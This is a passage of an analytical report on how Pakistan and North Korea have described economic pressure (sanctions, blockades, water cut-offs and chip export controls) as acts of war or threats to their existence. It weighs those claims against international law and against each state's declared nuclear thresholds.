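# Sanctions, Blockades and Chip Controls as Claimed Threats to Sovereignty in Nuclear Signaling

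## Economic pressure, acts of war and nuclear thresholds

Nuclear-armed states under economic pressure sometimes describe it as an act of war, a violation of their sovereignty or a threat to their existence, and their officials sometimes mention nuclear weapons in the same speech. The main cases concern Pakistan, North Korea, Russia and China. Much of the pressure on China consists of US limits on the sale of advanced chips, which supply the processing power ("compute") for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. These limits raise the newer question of whether a state could present falling behind in AI as grounds for a nuclear threat, and whether anyone would believe it.

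### Sanctions, blockades and export controls

Sanctions are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to punish or pressure a state without armed force. They work mostly through third parties: a government forbids its own banks, insurers and shipping firms to deal with the target, and often threatens to cut off foreign firms that keep dealing with it. Because nobody physically stops the goods, traders who accept the risk, usually for a discount, can keep trading, and the target gets better at evading sanctions with practice. Some sanctions take effect at once, such as a freeze on a central bank's foreign reserves, but the damage to a whole economy usually builds over months or years.

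A blockade is the use of military force to stop ships, aircraft or goods from reaching or leaving a territory. The law of naval warfare defines it more narrowly. *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) uses an expert manual's definition, in which a state at war prevents all vessels or aircraft, including neutral ones, from entering or leaving specified enemy coastal areas. A search for contraband, by contrast, targets particular goods that the enemy could use in the fighting. According to Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026), the blockading state must declare the blockade publicly, apply it impartially to ships of every nation and commit enough forces to make it effective. A captain who ignores a sanctions list risks a fine or the loss of insurance, while one who ignores a blockade risks losing the ship. On November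 26, 2026, US aircraft fired precision munitions into the stern of a Palau-flagged merchant vessel that had left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, according to Reuters' *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

Iran, which has no known nuclear weapons, has faced both sanctions and a blockade on its oil trade, so we can compare how quickly they work. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed strict sanctions, Iranian exports fell from a peak of 2.8 million barrels a day to 680,000 by mid-2020, according to the energy research group EPRINC. Lax enforcement and skillful evasion then helped exports recover to roughly 2 million. China bought most of the oil, at $2 to $4 a barrel below the international benchmark price.

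The United States began enforcing a naval blockade on April 13, 2026, during its war with Iran. Iranian oil exports averaged nearly 1.9 million barrels a day in March, 1.34 million in April and about 209,000 in May, according to Reuters' *Iranian oil exports fall to lowest level in six years, data shows* (2026). The blockade cut exports by almost nine tenths in under two months, whereas sanctions had taken about two years to cut them by three quarters. The United States reinstated the blockade on July 14, and two months later no Iranian crude cargo had made it through the Strait of Hormuz to China, according to ship-tracking data reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Claire Jungman of the tracking firm Vortexa said some crude had got out every month even at the height of the sanctions in 2019–20.

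The comparison does not fully isolate the blockade's effect. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran oil exports 'near zero' as US blockade reshapes Gulf trade*, notes that the US Treasury kept tightening sanctions through the same months and that attacks had also disrupted the trade. But Iran was already under sanctions and at war in March, when it still exported 1.9 million barrels a day, and the big change in mid-April was the US naval blockade.

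Export controls are rules that forbid or license the sale of particular goods or technology, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. They do harm more slowly than sanctions or blockades. A country that can no longer buy new chips keeps the ones it has, and its power stations, farms and army keep working as before. But it loses growth. Other countries keep buying each new generation of chips, so the gap widens every year, except to the extent that the target can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make its own. This harm is hard to call an attack because it depends on how fast other countries advance and doesn't happen on any particular day.

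### Where the law draws the line

International law separates sanctions from blockades by the means a state uses, not by the damage done. Under Article 41 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may respond to threats to peace with measures "not involving the use of armed force", up to a complete interruption of economic relations and of sea and air links. If it considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to act with air, sea or land forces, including by blockade. A blockade therefore falls under Article 42 even if it does less harm than a total embargo under Article 41. Both articles concern the Council's own powers, so sanctions that the United States or the European Union adopts alone don't rest on Article 41, and lawyers argue about them on other grounds. The Charter still classes blockade as armed force and economic embargo as a measure short of it.

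For states acting on their own, the main rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Rob McLaughlin, quoted in Just Security, hold that a blockade is a use of force even before anyone fires at a ship trying to break it. The Trump administration has conceded that a military blockade is a use of force under the Charter. This concession is good evidence because the administration was running a blockade at the time and had a strong reason to deny the point.

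The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), which forms the annex to Resolution 3314, goes further. Article 3 lists acts that qualify as aggression, and item (c) is the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces. Nothing on the list is purely economic, and Article 1 defines aggression as the use of armed force. There is some give in the text, though:

- Under Article 2, the Security Council may decide that an act was not grave enough to count.
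- Under Article 4 the list is not exhaustive, so a state under sanctions could ask the Council to recognize its own case as aggression. It would have to get past Article 1 first.
- Article 6 leaves alone the cases in which the Charter makes force lawful, which could include a blockade in self-defense.

The resolution is also guidance for the Council and carries less weight than a treaty. "Aggression" is not quite the same as the "armed attack" that gives a state the right of self-defense under Article 51. The United States has historically regarded any use of force as an armed attack, while the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considers some uses of force too minor to qualify. A blockaded state therefore has a strong but contestable claim to fight back, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. A state under sanctions alone can't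 base that claim on these texts. In either case, justifying nuclear use would require a separate and much harder argument.

Nicaragua challenged the legality of a unilateral embargo at the ICJ in the 1980s. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and, on May 1, 1985, declared a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's counsel admitted that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention in the country's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ (1986) rejected this argument. It held that it could not regard the economic measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, and that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific obligation commits it to.

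The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956 that required a year's notice to end it. Washington gave notice on the same day that it declared the embargo. The ICJ found by twelve votes to three that the embargo, along with US attacks on Nicaraguan territory, had breached the treaty. The treaty's exception for "essential security interests" did not justify the embargo, because the judges wanted evidence that it was necessary to protect those interests, and the president's own finding of a threat was not enough.

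In the same judgment, the court found that the US mining of Nicaraguan ports was an unlawful use of force and a violation of sovereignty. The mines and the embargo both reduced Nicaragua's trade, but the court treated only the mining as force. Its ruling on the embargo is fairly narrow. It covers the measures Nicaragua complained of and leaves aside general trade agreements, so it doesn't establish that economic pressure could never amount to unlawful intervention. But it seriously weakens the case of any government that claims an embargo in itself violates its sovereignty.

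When warships stop tankers to enforce sanctions, the target has some grounds for calling the sanctions a blockade. Three days after the blockade of Iran began, the US military claimed a right to board ships under US sanctions wherever they were. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* describes the reported seizure of the tanker *Tifani* in the Indian Ocean, far from the blockaded coast. The ship had loaded Iranian oil and sailed before Washington announced any blockade. Just Security's *Five "Blockades" and One Legal Problem* (2026) counts five distinct operations in the conflict and argues that the United States has been treating separate legal powers as a single "blockade".

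Chapter VII of the UN Charter uses the terms "threat to the peace", "breach of the peace", "act of aggression" and "armed attack", but not "act of war". A government that calls sanctions an act of war is making a political claim, and the phrase alone gives it no legal right to respond with force.

### Declared thresholds and nuclear signals

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Its actual plans are secret and may differ. The nuclear threshold is the condition under which the state says it would, or might, use nuclear weapons, such as a nuclear attack, an invasion or a danger to the state's existence. A state with a no-first-use policy sets the threshold very high, because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. A nuclear signal is any statement, document, alert or deployment meant to make an adversary think about nuclear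 use. Signals are often much looser than declaratory policy.

Governments have good reasons to keep a threshold vague. Suppose a state announced that it would use nuclear weapons if a foreign power cut its exports by 80 percent. The adversary would learn that a 70 percent cut was safe, and might impose one. If exports did fall by 80 percent, the state's leaders would have to choose between committing a catastrophic act and showing publicly that they had been bluffing. A phrase like "a threat to our existence" avoids both problems, because the state that issued the threat decides when the condition is met.

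Vagueness also carries risks. An adversary may cross a threshold without recognizing it, or hear the phrase so often that it stops believing the threshold is real. Vague wording lets officials use an interview to make a threshold written for military attack seem to cover financial sanctions, without changing the doctrine's text. A speech about sanctions is therefore weak evidence about doctrine, and even weaker evidence about what the armed forces are preparing to do.

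Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an action, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo one. A state that fears a blockade can try to deter it before the first warship arrives. Sanctions and export controls are usually in force by the time the target objects, so nuclear signaling about them is mostly an attempt at compellence. To comply, the other government would have to back down in public from something it has already done.

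### Three questions for any statement

Statements from different countries become easier to compare if one puts the same three questions to each.

1. How did the speaker label the pressure? The labels run from harm to the country's interests, through violation of sovereignty and act of war, to threat to existence.
2. How did the speaker link nuclear weapons to it? There may be no link at all. Otherwise the speaker may mention the weapons, promise to build more, announce a higher alert or threaten use.
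3. Who spoke, and in what form? It could be a commentator, an official or a leader, and the words could stand in a diplomatic note or in a law or doctrine.

Governments routinely complain that a measure harms their interests, but a claim that it threatens the state's existence deserves the most attention, because declared nuclear thresholds tend to use that sort of language. Governments also change how they describe the same measure. On the day the US blockade began, Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, wrote to the Secretary-General that it was a "grave violation" of Iran's sovereignty, as AFP's *Iran slams US blockade as 'grave violation of sovereignty'* (2026) reported. In a later speech to the General Assembly, which TRT World covered, Iravani also called it "a clear act of aggression". Resolution 3314 supports using that label for a blockade, but it wouldn't support using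 it for sanctions.

The nuclear links differ in kind as well as strength. Building more warheads takes years, and the state may have wanted them anyway. An alert can change within hours what its forces are able to do. Statements also differ by who makes them. A television commentator doesn't commit the government, and a government can disown a junior official much more easily than a leader. Many people have usually reviewed a diplomatic note or a published doctrine, so its wording is more likely to be deliberate. A leader's offhand remark can still matter more than doctrine, because doctrine is general and the remark may concern a current crisis.

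In an invented example, a nuclear-armed country called Norland has lost access to foreign banks and advanced chips. Its deputy foreign minister tells a newspaper: "This economic siege is an act of war. Our enemies should remember what kind of weapons we have."

The minister calls the sanctions an act of war, which stops short of calling them a threat to the state's existence. The word "siege" hints at a blockade, but no warship has stopped anything, so the measures are still the kind covered by Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes armed force. The minister mentions nuclear weapons but promises no new ones, announces no alert and names no condition for use, so the listener has to infer the connection to the sanctions. The minister also ranks well below the leader and is talking to a reporter. If Norland's doctrine reserves nuclear weapons for threats to the state's existence, the minister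 hasn't claimed that the sanctions meet that threshold. A headline saying that Norland threatens nuclear war over sanctions would be wrong, though the minister might welcome it.

Now suppose that Norland's president says on television that the chip controls threaten the nation's existence, and announces that the missile forces are on higher alert. The sanctions and the law are the same as before, but all three answers have changed. Other governments can also check whether the missile forces did anything different that night. If they saw no change, it remains an open question whether the alert took place.

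## Pakistan's red line on economic strangling, 2002 to 2026

Pakistan is the clearest case of a senior official naming economic pressure as a condition for nuclear use. *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002) describes a visit during which the two physicists met Lt. Gen. Khalid Kidwai, head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military staff that runs the country's nuclear arsenal. They came from the Landau Network, an arms control institute that the Italian foreign ministry regularly consulted. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After an attack on its parliament in December 2001, India mobilized nearly 800,000 troops and threatened war.

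### What Kidwai said

Kidwai told the visitors that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were aimed solely at India, and that Pakistan would use them only if its "very existence" as a state was at stake. If deterrence failed, any of four conditions could lead to their use:

- India attacks Pakistan and conquers a large part of its territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
- India proceeds to the "economic strangling" of Pakistan.
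- India pushes Pakistan into political destabilization or creates large-scale internal subversion.

A footnote gives a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus River as examples of economic strangling. The footnote does not make clear whether Kidwai supplied them.

India is the actor in all four of Kidwai's conditions, so a world oil shock or an American embargo wouldn't count, however severe. Both examples of economic strangling involve physically stopping ships or a river. Neither involves sanctions, although Pakistan had come under them after its 1998 tests. The list is much narrower than people suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that a nuclear state treats economic pressure in general as a nuclear matter.

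It is also reported speech, and Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini warned that their quotation marks conveyed what people meant, perhaps not their exact words. Kidwai told them that Pakistan did not intend, for the time being, to develop and publish a nuclear doctrine as India had. But he spoke with authority. He was secretary of the committee that oversees the possible use of the weapons, and he ran the division for nearly fourteen years. In 2023 he was still advising the National Command Authority, the top nuclear decision-making body, according to USI of India's *Pakistan Nuclear Rhetoric*.

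Pakistan soon treated the list as its own. In May 2002 an Indian cabinet minister hinted that India might scrap the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the basin's rivers between the two countries. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) recount in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* that Pakistan reminded India of Kidwai's red lines and warned that "economic strangulation" would breach them. In April, Pakistan's ruler, Gen. Pervez Musharraf, had described a higher threshold, telling a German magazine that the pressure to use nuclear weapons would become too great only if Pakistan risked being "wiped off the map".

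Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai named such extreme circumstances to calm Western fears that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early in a war. That fits his audience, which was Italian, not Indian. But Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022 and has some interest in the more favorable reading. Whatever Kidwai intended, the same list served as a warning four months later.

### Why Pakistan would want the line

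Most of Pakistan's foreign trade passes through Karachi. The country's major seaports carry nearly 95 percent of its trade by volume. Karachi Port handled 54 million tonnes of cargo in the 2025 fiscal year and nearby Port Qasim about 45 million, according to *Pakistan's major ports operate at half capacity* (Awan, 2026). Pakistan would struggle to break a blockade with conventional forces. Gen. Aslam Beg, a former army chief, told the Landau Network visitors that India's army was three times the size of Pakistan's, its air force five times and its navy six times.

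India has the advantage of being upstream of Pakistan. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty leaves Pakistan most of the water in the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry roughly four fifths of the basin's flow. Pakistan's government calls this water a lifeline for 240 million people. If India were to cut it off, Pakistan could not restore the flow by defending its own territory, and would have to negotiate or attack dams or other water works on the Indian side.

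If Pakistan threatened to use nuclear weapons only in response to an invasion, India could try a siege instead. The economic condition is meant to deter that.

### How long a blockade would take to bite

Fuel would probably run short first. On March 16, 2026, when war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet from the Persian Gulf, officials gave unusually detailed figures for Pakistan's reserves. *Pakistan has oil reserves for days, not months* (Naqvi, 2026) reported that the country had enough crude oil for 11 days, diesel for 21, petrol for 27, jet fuel for 14 and bottled gas for nine.

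Those figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose India closed the sea completely and sales continued at the normal rate.

1. Pakistan imports about 72 percent of the crude its refineries use, according to Malik (2025), in *Time for reserves*. Domestic wells would keep supplying the rest, which would stretch the 11 days of crude to about 15.
2. Until then the refineries could run normally. They make about 70 percent of the country's diesel and 30 percent of its petrol, going by import shares in Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan holds 392,000 metric tons of crude oil in stock*. Only the imported part would be missing.
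3. From about day 15 the refineries would have only domestic crude, and output would fall to little more than a quarter of normal. Petrol would run out around day 33 and diesel around day 36.

If rationing cut demand by a quarter from the start, petrol would last about six and a half weeks and diesel more than seven. The estimate could be off by weeks. The officials put the import share of crude at only 25 percent, which would make the diesel last much longer. Panic buying would shorten the time, and the figures don't show what the armed forces hold separately. Still, a complete blockade would take weeks, rather than days or years, to become desperate.

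The Hormuz crisis partly tested this. The war began on February 28 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to The Standard (2026). Pakistan normally gets up to 90 percent of its imported oil and liquefied natural gas through the strait and has no strategic petroleum reserve, according to Marine Link's *Pakistan Plans Boost of Domestic Oil Reserves as Hormuz Constraints Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026). The government raised petrol prices by 21 percent and diesel prices by almost as much, and the navy began escorting merchant ships. A month into the war, diesel stocks still covered 23 to 24 days, according to the Press Information Department's *Cabinet Committee Reviews Fuel Stocks, Notes Stable Supply Amid Global Volatility* (2026).

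Pakistan coped because some cargoes kept arriving and it could pay for them. Mercy Corps' *From Hormuz to the Frontlines of Hunger* (2026) credits the country's improved finances, including foreign reserves of $21.4 billion in late February, with helping the government absorb part of the shock. Money would help much less against an Indian blockade, because ships could not deliver the fuel. Even during the Hormuz crisis, officials expected buying Russian oil to take 35 to 40 days, about as long as petrol and diesel would last with every port closed.

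### The Indus dispute of 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced the next day that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". The move closely resembled the second example in the Landau Network's footnote. Pakistan's National Security Committee, chaired by Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, responded within a day.

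In the official text (Press Information Department, 2025), the committee rejected the suspension and pointed out that the treaty has no provision for one. It declared that Pakistan would treat "[a]ny attempt to stop or divert the flow of water belonging to Pakistan" under the treaty, or the "usurpation of the rights of lower riparian" (the downstream country), as "an Act of War". It said Pakistan would respond to either "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power".

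The committee applied the term "Act of War" to stopping or diverting water, but not to suspending the treaty. India could therefore suspend the treaty for years without doing what the committee had expressly called an act of war. Pakistan's immediate response was economic and diplomatic. It closed its airspace to Indian airlines, suspended all trade with India and cut the size of India's mission in Islamabad.

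The word "nuclear" doesn't appear in the statement. The Wire's *Pakistan Retaliates to India's Measures* interprets "complete spectrum" as a pointed reference to nuclear weapons, and the phrase resembles "full spectrum deterrence", Pakistan's name for its nuclear policy. Yusuf and Zeb call it a tangential reference and find no nuclear signaling of note in the whole crisis. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, agrees that neither side made nuclear threats. Sood is a former Indian diplomat and Yusuf a former Pakistani official, so their agreement carries some weight. The phrase was probably a deliberate but deniable hint, since a committee reviewing the statement would have noticed the resemblance.

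The 2025 statement is better documented than Kidwai's list, since a prime minister's committee published its exact text, while Kidwai's words survive in two visitors' notes. But Kidwai explicitly tied economic strangling to nuclear use, whereas the committee left readers to infer the link. The Express Tribune (2025) reported a blunter statement that year by Najam Sethi, a journalist rather than an official, who said on television that Pakistan might resort to nuclear weapons if India blocked its water or strangled its economy.

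### The fighting of May 2025

India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on May 7 and said it had hit only terrorist targets. Pakistan said the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Both sides then used drones, missiles and artillery. On May 10 India struck nine Pakistani military airfields, and a ceasefire took effect that afternoon, 87 hours after the fighting began. The fighting killed nearly 70 people, according to DW.

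The most serious nuclear episode of those days concerned a reported meeting of Pakistan's National Command Authority. US officials stepped up their calls to both capitals after seeing reports that Pakistan was scheduling the meeting. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called a meeting and then cancelled it. Pakistan's defence minister said on May 10 that no meeting had taken place. The reports came while the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, so the episode relates more to Kidwai's condition about destroyed forces than to his condition about economic strangling.

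The war didn't test Pakistan's economic red line. Sood's account of the fighting includes no blockade of Karachi. India had a simpler reason than Kidwai's warning not to try one, because the war was too short for a blockade to cause shortages. Even Pakistan's supply of bottled gas would have lasted five days longer than the war. On May 12 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India, and repeated an older line that blood and water cannot flow together.

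### How matters stood in late 2026

The treaty was still suspended in October 2026 and India's terms had not changed, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). India says it will restore the treaty only when Pakistan ends its support for cross-border terrorism. However, India has gained very little water so far. It can use little more of the western rivers until it builds reservoirs, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) estimates that large-scale storage or diversion is years away.

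In June Pakistan objected to India's flushing of silt from the Salal Dam and to a planned tunnel linking the Chenab to the Beas, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026). The tunnel matters more for the red line because it would carry water from the Chenab, which the treaty leaves mainly to Pakistan, to the Beas, which is one of India's rivers. That would clearly be a diversion as the committee worded it. India also dismissed a recent arbitration award as "null and void". Pakistan hosted an international conference on the treaty around the start of July, according to India TV News' *Pakistan takes Indus Waters Treaty matter at global conference* (2026).

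### Can anyone believe it?

Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini put the main objection to Kidwai in person, asking whether the conditions were too broad and vaguely defined, and whether that raised the risk of accidental nuclear war. Kidwai replied that rational leaders would avoid getting close to the threshold. The visitors were not reassured, and compared the arrangement to a local "doomsday machine". They also noticed that nobody had discussed what Indian retaliation would do to Pakistan.

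Sceptics can also argue that the harm is too slow to make a nuclear threat credible. On each day of a blockade, Pakistan's leaders would be comparing one more day of shortages with a nuclear war in which India could strike back. They could instead attack the blockading ships, ration fuel or appeal to Washington, and they would still have those options the next day. A nuclear threat over water is even less credible, because a dam takes years to build and no single day of construction amounts to strangling. Repetition may also have weakened such threats. Hoodbhoy and Mian, in *The India-Pakistan Conflict*, describe repeated nuclear threats during the 2002 standoff, and policy makers and a public who seemed unafraid of nuclear war.

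Pakistan's low oil stocks are also evidence, though fairly weak, that its government did not seriously expect economic strangulation to end in nuclear war. A 1983 war-planning rule required at least 45 days of oil stocks, according to SDPI's *A Nation One Blockade Away*, and Pakistan held about half that in 2026. A government that expected such a war might have built up its stocks, but storage is expensive for a country on an IMF program, and governments everywhere neglect emergency stocks.

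Defenders of the red line reply that its vagueness is deliberate. According to Sood, Pakistan holds that ambiguity strengthens deterrence against an opponent with stronger conventional forces. Even a small chance that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons over a blockade might be enough to make one unattractive to India, whatever scholars conclude about how often nuclear threats succeed. Kidwai, by then retired from the army, returned to the theme in London in 2020 and warned India not to take Pakistan's nuclear capability for a bluff, as The News International's *Don't take Pak nuclear capability as a bluff* reported.

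The slow pace of economic strangling could even help Pakistan. Sood argues, as do Yusuf and Zeb, that Pakistan aims its nuclear signals largely at the United States, hoping Washington will restrain India. Five weeks of dwindling fuel would give American diplomats time to act, and Pakistan would have good reason to keep mentioning its red line while they did.

This reply is much more convincing for a blockade than for water. A blockade starts on a known day with an act of armed force and could bring Pakistan close to a standstill within two months. An Indian planner would have to take some risk of nuclear use seriously, if only because the blockade might lead to a wider war. India can change the rivers in small steps, and Pakistan has so far met those steps with protests, legal argument and conferences. Each such response gives India less reason to think that the next step is dangerous.

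## North Korea: from "act of war" to "sanctions don't work"

No real blockade has yet tested Pakistan's red line on economic strangling, but North Korea has lived under United Nations sanctions since 2006. Its officials have repeatedly called them an act of war or a declaration of war, which makes North Korea the best case for checking what a government does after using such language. It has never launched a military attack that it justified by sanctions. At different times it has frozen its reactors, tested a bomb, started enriching uranium and entered talks.

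### 1994: threats before any sanctions

In the spring of 1994 North Korea, which had not yet tested a bomb, removed spent fuel from its main reactor in a way that made it harder for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to work out how much plutonium the country had. The United States, Japan and South Korea called for UN sanctions. On June 4 North Korea's ambassador in Beijing, Chu Chang Jun, repeated that his country would regard "any kind of economic sanctions" as "a declaration of war", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Steps Up Pressure on N. Korea* (1994). President Bill Clinton said the same day that sanctions were clearly not an act of war.

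Two days later, the committee that oversaw North Korea's relations with the South declared, "Sanctions mean outright war." The Moscow Times' *North Korea Threatens War If Sanctions Levied* reported that officials in Seoul saw no sign of troops massing at the border.

The foreign ministry had been more careful. In *Statement Dated 1 June 1994 by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry*, circulated by the IAEA (1994), the spokesman warned that sanctions would bring "decisive counter-measures", by which North Korea would free itself from restrictions on its nuclear work. The statement did not threaten war. It also matched later events more closely, because North Korea left the IAEA that month. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for two new ones of a type less suited to making bombs.

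The Security Council never voted on sanctions in 1994, so nobody found out whether North Korea meant its threat. North Korea was trying to prevent sanctions rather than undo existing ones, and the threat may have helped. But China and Russia were reluctant to support sanctions anyway, and either could have vetoed them.

### 2006: Resolution 1718

By 2006 Pyongyang was using the phrase "declaration of war" fairly freely. Hayes and Bruce (2011), in *Supporting Online Material*, collected statements carried by KCNA, the state news agency. In October 2002 the foreign ministry used the phrase to describe Washington's decision to list North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" and a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It added that political, economic and military pressure threatened the country's "right to existence", and that North Korea was entitled to nuclear weapons in response.

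The claim that sanctions fail is nearly as old. In June 2006 the ministry said that five decades of history had proved US sanctions "unworkable". In the same statement it refused to return to talks on its nuclear program while the sanctions lasted. It also promised to make the United States pay for the financial losses they had caused, thereby admitting that the sanctions had done some damage.

In July 2006 the Security Council condemned North Korea's missile tests. On October 3 North Korea's foreign ministry called that resolution a de facto "declaration of war", accused Washington of spreading "sanctions and blockade" to bring down the socialist system, and announced that the country would test a nuclear weapon. The test took place six days later. Preparing a nuclear test takes far longer than the eleven weeks between the resolution and the announcement, so the sanctions were more a justification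 than a cause.

On October 14 the Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned the sale of major arms to North Korea and ordered inspections of its cargo. The ministry replied that the resolution "cannot be construed otherwise than a declaration of war", according to Reuters' *North Korea promises response to U.N. sanctions* (2006). Its reason was that the resolution followed an American plan to destroy the North Korean system. Pyongyang also threatened "merciless blows" against anyone who attacked it (RFE/RL, 2006), but not over the sanctions alone.

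Two weeks later North Korean, Chinese and American representatives met informally, and China announced that the six-country nuclear talks would resume, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korean Test Provokes Widespread Condemnation*. North Korea began disabling its nuclear facilities under an October 2007 agreement. It stopped in August 2008, complaining that Washington had kept it on the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

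### 2009: from sanctions to ships

In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that it said carried a satellite. Its critics regarded the launch as a missile test and talked of new sanctions. South Korea was considering joining the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. On April 18 a spokesman for the North Korean army's General Staff said the army would treat either step as "a declaration of a war", and pointed out that Seoul is only 50 kilometers from the border.

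Both steps followed. South Korea joined the initiative in May, the day after North Korea's second nuclear test, and on June 12 the Council tightened the sanctions with Resolution 1874. North Korea did not go to war. The foreign ministry's reply of June 13, which Hayes and Bruce reproduce, set out three countermeasures:

- North Korea would turn all its newly extracted plutonium into weapons.
- It would begin enriching uranium.
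- It would regard an attempted blockade "of any kind" as an act of war and give "a decisive military response".

The ministry no longer called the sanctions a declaration of war, although it said they were meant to suffocate the economy. It reserved "act of war" for a blockade, which is close to where international law draws the line for the use of force. The change suited North Korea, which would have had to explain why it wasn't fighting if it had called sanctions already in force an act of war. It could still hope to deter a blockade, because none had happened.

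Resolution 1874 asked states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas only with the consent of the country whose flag they flew. That summer the US Navy followed a North Korean freighter, the *Kang Nam 1*, which turned back without anyone boarding it or firing a shot. North Korea acted on its promise to enrich uranium, and in November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge hall.

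### March 2013: a nuclear threat on the day of a vote

On March 7, 2013, hours before the UN Security Council voted on Resolution 2094, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said the country would exercise its right to a pre-emptive nuclear attack. The spokesman justified this by claiming that the United States was about to start a nuclear war, citing joint US and South Korean military exercises as evidence. The spokesman addressed the sanctions separately, warning that a new resolution would make North Korea take further countermeasures sooner. Because of the timing, people often remember the statement as a nuclear threat over sanctions.

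The timing was probably deliberate, and a diplomat about to vote would have found it hard to separate the nuclear threat from the sanctions. But the stated condition for nuclear use was a coming attack, so this case doesn't show North Korea treating sanctions as a nuclear threshold.

The Council passed the resolution unanimously. North Korea declared the 1953 armistice void, announced that it would restart its plutonium reactor and, on April 1, adopted a law on its nuclear status. A spokesman had promised pre-emption less than four weeks earlier, but the law was much milder and left it out. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarizes the law as reserving the weapons for deterring an invasion or attack by a nuclear state and for retaliating. North Korea would not use them against non-nuclear states unless those states joined a nuclear state in an invasion or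 attack.

### December 2017: Resolution 2397

On December 22, 2017, after North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile, the Council unanimously passed the harshest of these resolutions. According to Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea says new UN sanctions an act of war*, Resolution 2397:

- capped refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year, a cut of nearly 90 percent;
- capped crude oil at 4 million barrels a year;
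- required countries to send North Korean workers home within 24 months;
- committed the Council to further cuts if North Korea tested another nuclear weapon or intercontinental missile.

The cap on refined products comes to roughly three liters per person per year for a population of about 26 million, not counting what the country could refine from its crude.

Two days later the foreign ministry called the resolution "a grave infringement upon the sovereignty of our Republic" and "an act of war". It said the measures amounted to a complete economic blockade. It promised to "further consolidate our self-defensive nuclear deterrence", and boasted that North Korea could now pose a substantial nuclear threat to the US mainland.

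The phrase "complete economic blockade" was inaccurate. The resolution still allowed 4.5 million barrels of oil a year, and no navy was closing North Korea's ports. Even a total embargo would not legally have been a blockade. The complaint about severity had more merit, because earlier resolutions had already banned most of the country's main exports.

The ministry linked the sanctions to nuclear weapons by promising to build more of them, but it named no condition for using them. It also threatened every country that had voted for the resolution with a "heavy price". Taken literally, that threat included North Korea's most important partners, since Russia had voted in favor and China had negotiated the text, as NPR (2017) reported. North Korea did not retaliate against either country.

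In a speech on January 1, 2018, Kim Jong Un ordered the mass production of warheads and offered to send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. He suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April and met President Donald Trump in Singapore in June. When they met again in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea asked for relief from the main UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, including Resolution 2397, and the talks broke down largely over that request. This is some of the best evidence that sanctions hurt North Korea, because its leader was willing to bargain with part of the nuclear program to get them lifted.

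### The 2022 law and its last condition

North Korea replaced the 2013 law on September 8, 2022. According to a summary of KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), the nuclear forces exist to defend the country's sovereignty, territorial integrity and fundamental interests. CSIS lists five conditions for using them:

1. An attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has taken place or is imminent.
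2. A nuclear or non-nuclear strike on the leadership or the nuclear command has taken place or is imminent.
3. A lethal military attack on important strategic targets has taken place or is imminent.
4. In a war, nuclear use is unavoidable to stop the fighting from spreading or to seize the initiative.
5. A situation causes a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people.

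North Korean law now allowed pre-emption. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes that this goes further than Russia's doctrine because North Korea claims the right to strike before a non-nuclear attack has happened.

The wording of the fifth condition allows it to cover economic collapse. The other four conditions require an attack or a war, but the fifth doesn't specify an attacker or a weapon. NK News' *Full text* describes it as covering unspecified "other" cases. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, concludes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the law sets essentially no restrictions on use. North Korea has previously said that economic pressure threatens its right to exist, so its officials could reuse that language to link economic collapse to the fifth condition.

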